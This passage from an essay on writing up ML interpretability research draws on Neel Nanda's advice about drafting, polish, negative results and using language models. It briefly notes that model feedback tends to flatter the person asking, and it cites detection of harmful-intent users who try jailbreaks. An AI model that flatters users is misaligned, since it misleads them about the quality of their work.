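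But the checker needs to see more than the draft. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting an automated reviewer alone, and reports that reviewers who also had the material behind each paper found more failures. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and points out the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

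These failures suggest some easy precautions for a junior researcher, though they are inferences and not taken from a published checklist. She can have the system log every run automatically, including the ones it abandons, and compare the log with the write-up. Before a blind review, she can give the files neutral names herself. She can read 20 randomly chosen outputs in full, repeat the main result with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), and run fewer experiments at once. The MATS fellow settled on two, plus an occasional small job such as plotting.

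## How finished a write-up needs to be

Nanda seems to contradict himself on how finished a write-up needs to be. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says it "doesn't need to be polished". But he also tells MATS applicants not to rush theirs, and considers it a common mistake to treat writing as an afterthought.

A write-up can be clear without being polished. Readers need to know what the author claims, what the evidence is and how much it supports, but they can do without elegant sentences or a formal layout. Writing clearly takes longer than most writers expect, because they have spent months on the project and the reader is new to it. Nanda calls this the illusion of transparency and tells researchers to assume they will suffer from it.

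Accepting good-enough write-ups is in some tension with *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, from May 2025, in which Nanda tells authors to polish the abstract highly and make the figures "glorious". But he is describing an ideal paper, and he admits in a footnote that he doesn't claim to follow the advice himself, especially in blog posts.

### From claims to full text

In Nanda's drafting order, the researcher writes finished prose as late as possible. She first reduces the project to one to three claims, each ideally supported by one to three key experiments. Nanda suggests describing the work aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back. The researcher should also ask whether the claim could be wrong even if the evidence is right.

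Next she writes the abstract, or a short summary for a blog post, and then a bullet-point outline, which she shows to other people. The introduction, figures and full text follow. Nanda varies the middle of this order, outlining the introduction before the rest of the paper in one version and allowing the figures to come before the introduction in another. In every version, feedback comes while changes are still easy to make. He finds an outline much quicker and easier to comment on than eight pages of dense prose, and suggests that people without a mentor swap papers with another author. He would cut anything from the outline if the author can't say what would go wrong without it. Cutting is easier at this stage because someone who has spent a morning perfecting a page will probably want to keep it.

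Writing a rough first draft is also a way to test the research. Nanda says writing often exposes holes and missing experiments, and that many people don't really understand their project until they have written it up. Suppose the researcher in the age example writes that her probe beats a classifier that sees only the words. When she looks up the numbers for the figure, she finds she tested the probe on new conversations but the classifier only on old ones. She can fix this in an afternoon if she wrote the draft early enough to leave time for it.

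Nanda recommends starting on the paper about a month before a conference deadline, which leaves time to get feedback, look for weaknesses and fix problems as well as write. He would also like authors to verify all the experiments worth mentioning, or at least three quarters of them, before they start writing.

### Where the effort should go

Nanda suggests, only half joking, spending about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. His reason is that readers spend about the same total time on each part. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1,000 people read the abstract for one minute, 200 read the introduction for five, and 25 read the main text for 40, each part gets 1,000 minutes of reading.

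An author with 80 hours would then spend 20 of them on a 200-word abstract, or six minutes per word. She would spend another 20 on 6,000 words of methods, results and appendices, or 12 seconds per word.

The rule gives too little weight to the 25 people who read everything, since they are the most likely to find a mistake or build on the work. But these readers mainly need complete and exact information, even if the prose is clumsy. Nanda wants full technical detail somewhere in the paper and sees little point in polishing appendices. He would like authors to use an appendix for what papers usually leave out, such as what went wrong, how they fixed it, and hunches they can't fully defend.

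He also names some parts that need little work. He thinks conclusions are often useless and can be skipped. The related-work section matters less to him if the introduction has already explained how the project differs from the closest earlier papers.

Figures need much more care than they did during exploration, when only the researcher had to read them. Nanda asks authors to decide what the reader should take away from each figure, emphasise that part, and explain in the caption how to interpret the figure.

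### Blog posts, papers and their bars

Nanda thinks the form of a write-up doesn't really matter. He says people overestimate the bar for arXiv, a public repository for papers that may not have been peer reviewed, and for workshops, usually smaller events attached to a large conference. If a researcher thinks she has learned something cool, he considers that worth a paper.

The table combines his descriptions of each form with inferences about the finish it needs.

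| Form | Who has to accept it | Finish it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | Nobody | Friends or collaborators can follow it |
| Blog post | Usually nobody | A summary at the top, then clear claims and evidence in any style |
| arXiv paper | An experienced author has to endorse a newcomer | The format of a paper, which takes little extra work after a good blog post |
| Workshop paper | Peer reviewers, with a much lower bar than at a conference | A tidy short paper, which can report early results |
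| Conference paper | Peer reviewers, with a fairly high but noisy bar | A full paper that follows academic conventions |

In all five forms, a researcher with weak evidence needs to keep the claim modest. The step up to a conference paper requires the most additional polish, and Nanda advises newcomers to write one with somebody who knows the conventions.

The benefit of that extra finish is uncertain. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers, and Nanda cites the finding that a second set would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights. He still accepts that a first or second paper at a top conference can help a career. As a compromise, he suggests spending most of the project on the best science possible and packaging it for reviewers at the end. If the packaging makes the paper noticeably worse, the authors can undo it before posting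 their public version.

### What Nanda's team left rough

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a progress update made of "snippets" that didn't yet meet its bar for a paper, including small investigations, replications and negative results. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same informal style to announce a more important decision, which was to give lower priority to the team's fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

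A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations with a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Many researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept the model uses. The team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect users with harmful intentions, even when those users tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes restricted to about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

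The post was visibly unfinished. It still contained a placeholder reading "TODO: LINK" and explained one scoring method twice in nearly the same words. It also included a new way of training autoencoders that the team hadn't tried on any practical task. When a reader questioned the training method, a team member replied that they would probably have checked it more if they were continuing the work, but "thought it better to release it than not".

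The team was much more careful with the evidence for its main conclusion. When the autoencoders did badly, the researchers worried that the training data had put them at a disadvantage, so they trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations. This closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also acknowledged that the autoencoders' latents had helped them discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, and that fixing such flaws had probably improved the linear probe used for comparison too. They didn't think their own results were enough to justify changing direction, so they also relied on negative results from other groups.

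The roughness did cause a problem, though. The reader who questioned the training method later realised that the post had already covered the objection. They had skipped the section with the caveats because it was headed "Conclusions", which they took for the end of the whole post. The missing link was a lapse in polish that did little harm. The ambiguous heading was worth taking a minute to fix, because it made an interested reader miss the main caveat.

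### Negative results and limitations

Nanda values a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result much more than a poorly supported positive one. He thinks researchers often resort to weak evidence because they believe only positive results are worth sharing.

Two of his MATS researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, also studied probes built on sparse autoencoders. They first published an informal post, then a paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they reported that their results had become "substantially more negative". In one test, letting the autoencoder probes use a whole text instead of only its last token raised the share of comparisons they won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. When the baseline got the same advantage, that share fell to 8.7 per cent. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win, but came to see a rigorous negative result as an important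 contribution. The result also met the highest standard in the table when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) published it as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Readers of the first post were too optimistic for a few months, which is a drawback of publishing early. The researchers limited the damage by announcing the change at the top of the new post. Anyone who publishes rough results should be prepared to do the same.

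Negative results can be hard to learn much from. Nanda points out that projects also fail through incompetence or bad luck, so readers need some evidence that the researcher was competent. In the age example, she could show that the same code detects something the model almost certainly represents, such as the language of the conversation. Nanda would count a negative result on a promising idea as novel, but he thinks many reviewers wouldn't.

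Authors should state limitations because they know the work much better than their readers, who may miss a flaw. Nanda thinks more highly of papers that do this clearly, though he isn't sure whether it helps or hurts their chances of publication. Limitations are most useful when stated specifically. "All 200 conversations were in English, and half were about school" helps a reader judge how far the result applies, but "our dataset may not be representative" could appear in any paper. If an hour's work would settle the question a limitation raises, the researcher should do the work instead of listing the limitation (an inference).

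### When redrafting is worth it

The best argument against publishing quickly is that some ideas take several drafts to get right. People who defend excellence say that a perfectionist tries to remove every flaw, while someone pursuing excellence makes the best part of the work as good as possible and accepts some flaws elsewhere. On this view, a writer with a simple point can write it up and post it. A writer who is still confused should use the first draft to find out what she thinks, ask for criticism, and be willing to start again. She can stop when the comments no longer make her want to change much. The effort may also improve her judgement, which would make her quick work better too.

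Nanda's argument for making many attempts and part of the case for excellence both assume that a few very good pieces have most of the influence. Defenders of excellence conclude instead that a writer should finish a nearly excellent piece. The two sides disagree about whether ten more hours would achieve more on the current draft or on a new one.

Critics reply that people often pursue excellence without asking what it achieves. One, who spent two decades in academic research, often found shortcuts that would save colleagues a lot of time and barely affect the outcome. The colleagues usually agreed, because they hadn't previously weighed the extra work against its benefits. The critic also sees no clear line between excellence and perfectionism. The counter-argument is that academics write too many papers that don't matter, and shouldn't start one until it has the potential to be excellent.

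A beginner who follows that advice may never start. Jeff Kaufman describes how this happens to bloggers in *Blogging Thresholds* (2016). Someone writes a very good post, feels proud of it, and no longer wants to publish anything worse. Most ideas are less insightful than the writer's best one, so each new post gets harder to publish. Kaufman thinks the best posts depend on the ideas and practice that come from writing many lesser ones, though he accepts that a writer who wants admiration should probably publish only a few excellent pieces. When he notices he isn't writing much, he tries to lower his standards until he starts again.

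Redrafting seems best suited to conceptual work, such as a definition, an argument or a research agenda, where the reasoning is most of the evidence and a confused draft may mean the idea is confused. It also suits the main claims and abstract of an empirical paper. Kaufman's advice fits sprint reports, replications and progress updates, where most of the value is in the results and the writer needs practice. The critic's question about whether the benefits justify the effort is most useful for the long middle of a paper, which few people read. In each case, a researcher can ask whether her last redraft changed her claims or how well a test reader understood them. If it changed neither, she should probably publish.

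### Fluent text is cheap

Nanda let his 2025 applicants write with language models, but made them responsible for the quality and said he would reject documents that read like "LLM slop", his term for low-quality generated text. He used a model himself for *How I Think About My Research Process*, crediting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author after giving it a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens of his old posts.

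He recommends using language models to get feedback and overcome writer's block, but tells researchers not to copy a generated draft into a paper. He finds that these drafts sometimes contain good ideas, and that frustration with a bad one can get a stuck author writing. He suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the text, since model feedback tends to be too favorable to the person asking.

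Fluent prose used to be some evidence that an author had taken care, but it is now weak evidence because anyone can generate it in seconds. In September 2025, Nanda thought generated text was often easy to recognise. If newer models make it harder to spot, readers will have even less reason to trust fluent text. They can learn more from exact numbers, randomly chosen examples and an account of what failed, especially if they can check these against the code and data. An applicant with an hour left would do better to check every number in her summary against her research log than to have a model smooth the prose, which might remove a qualifier she needed, such as "probably".
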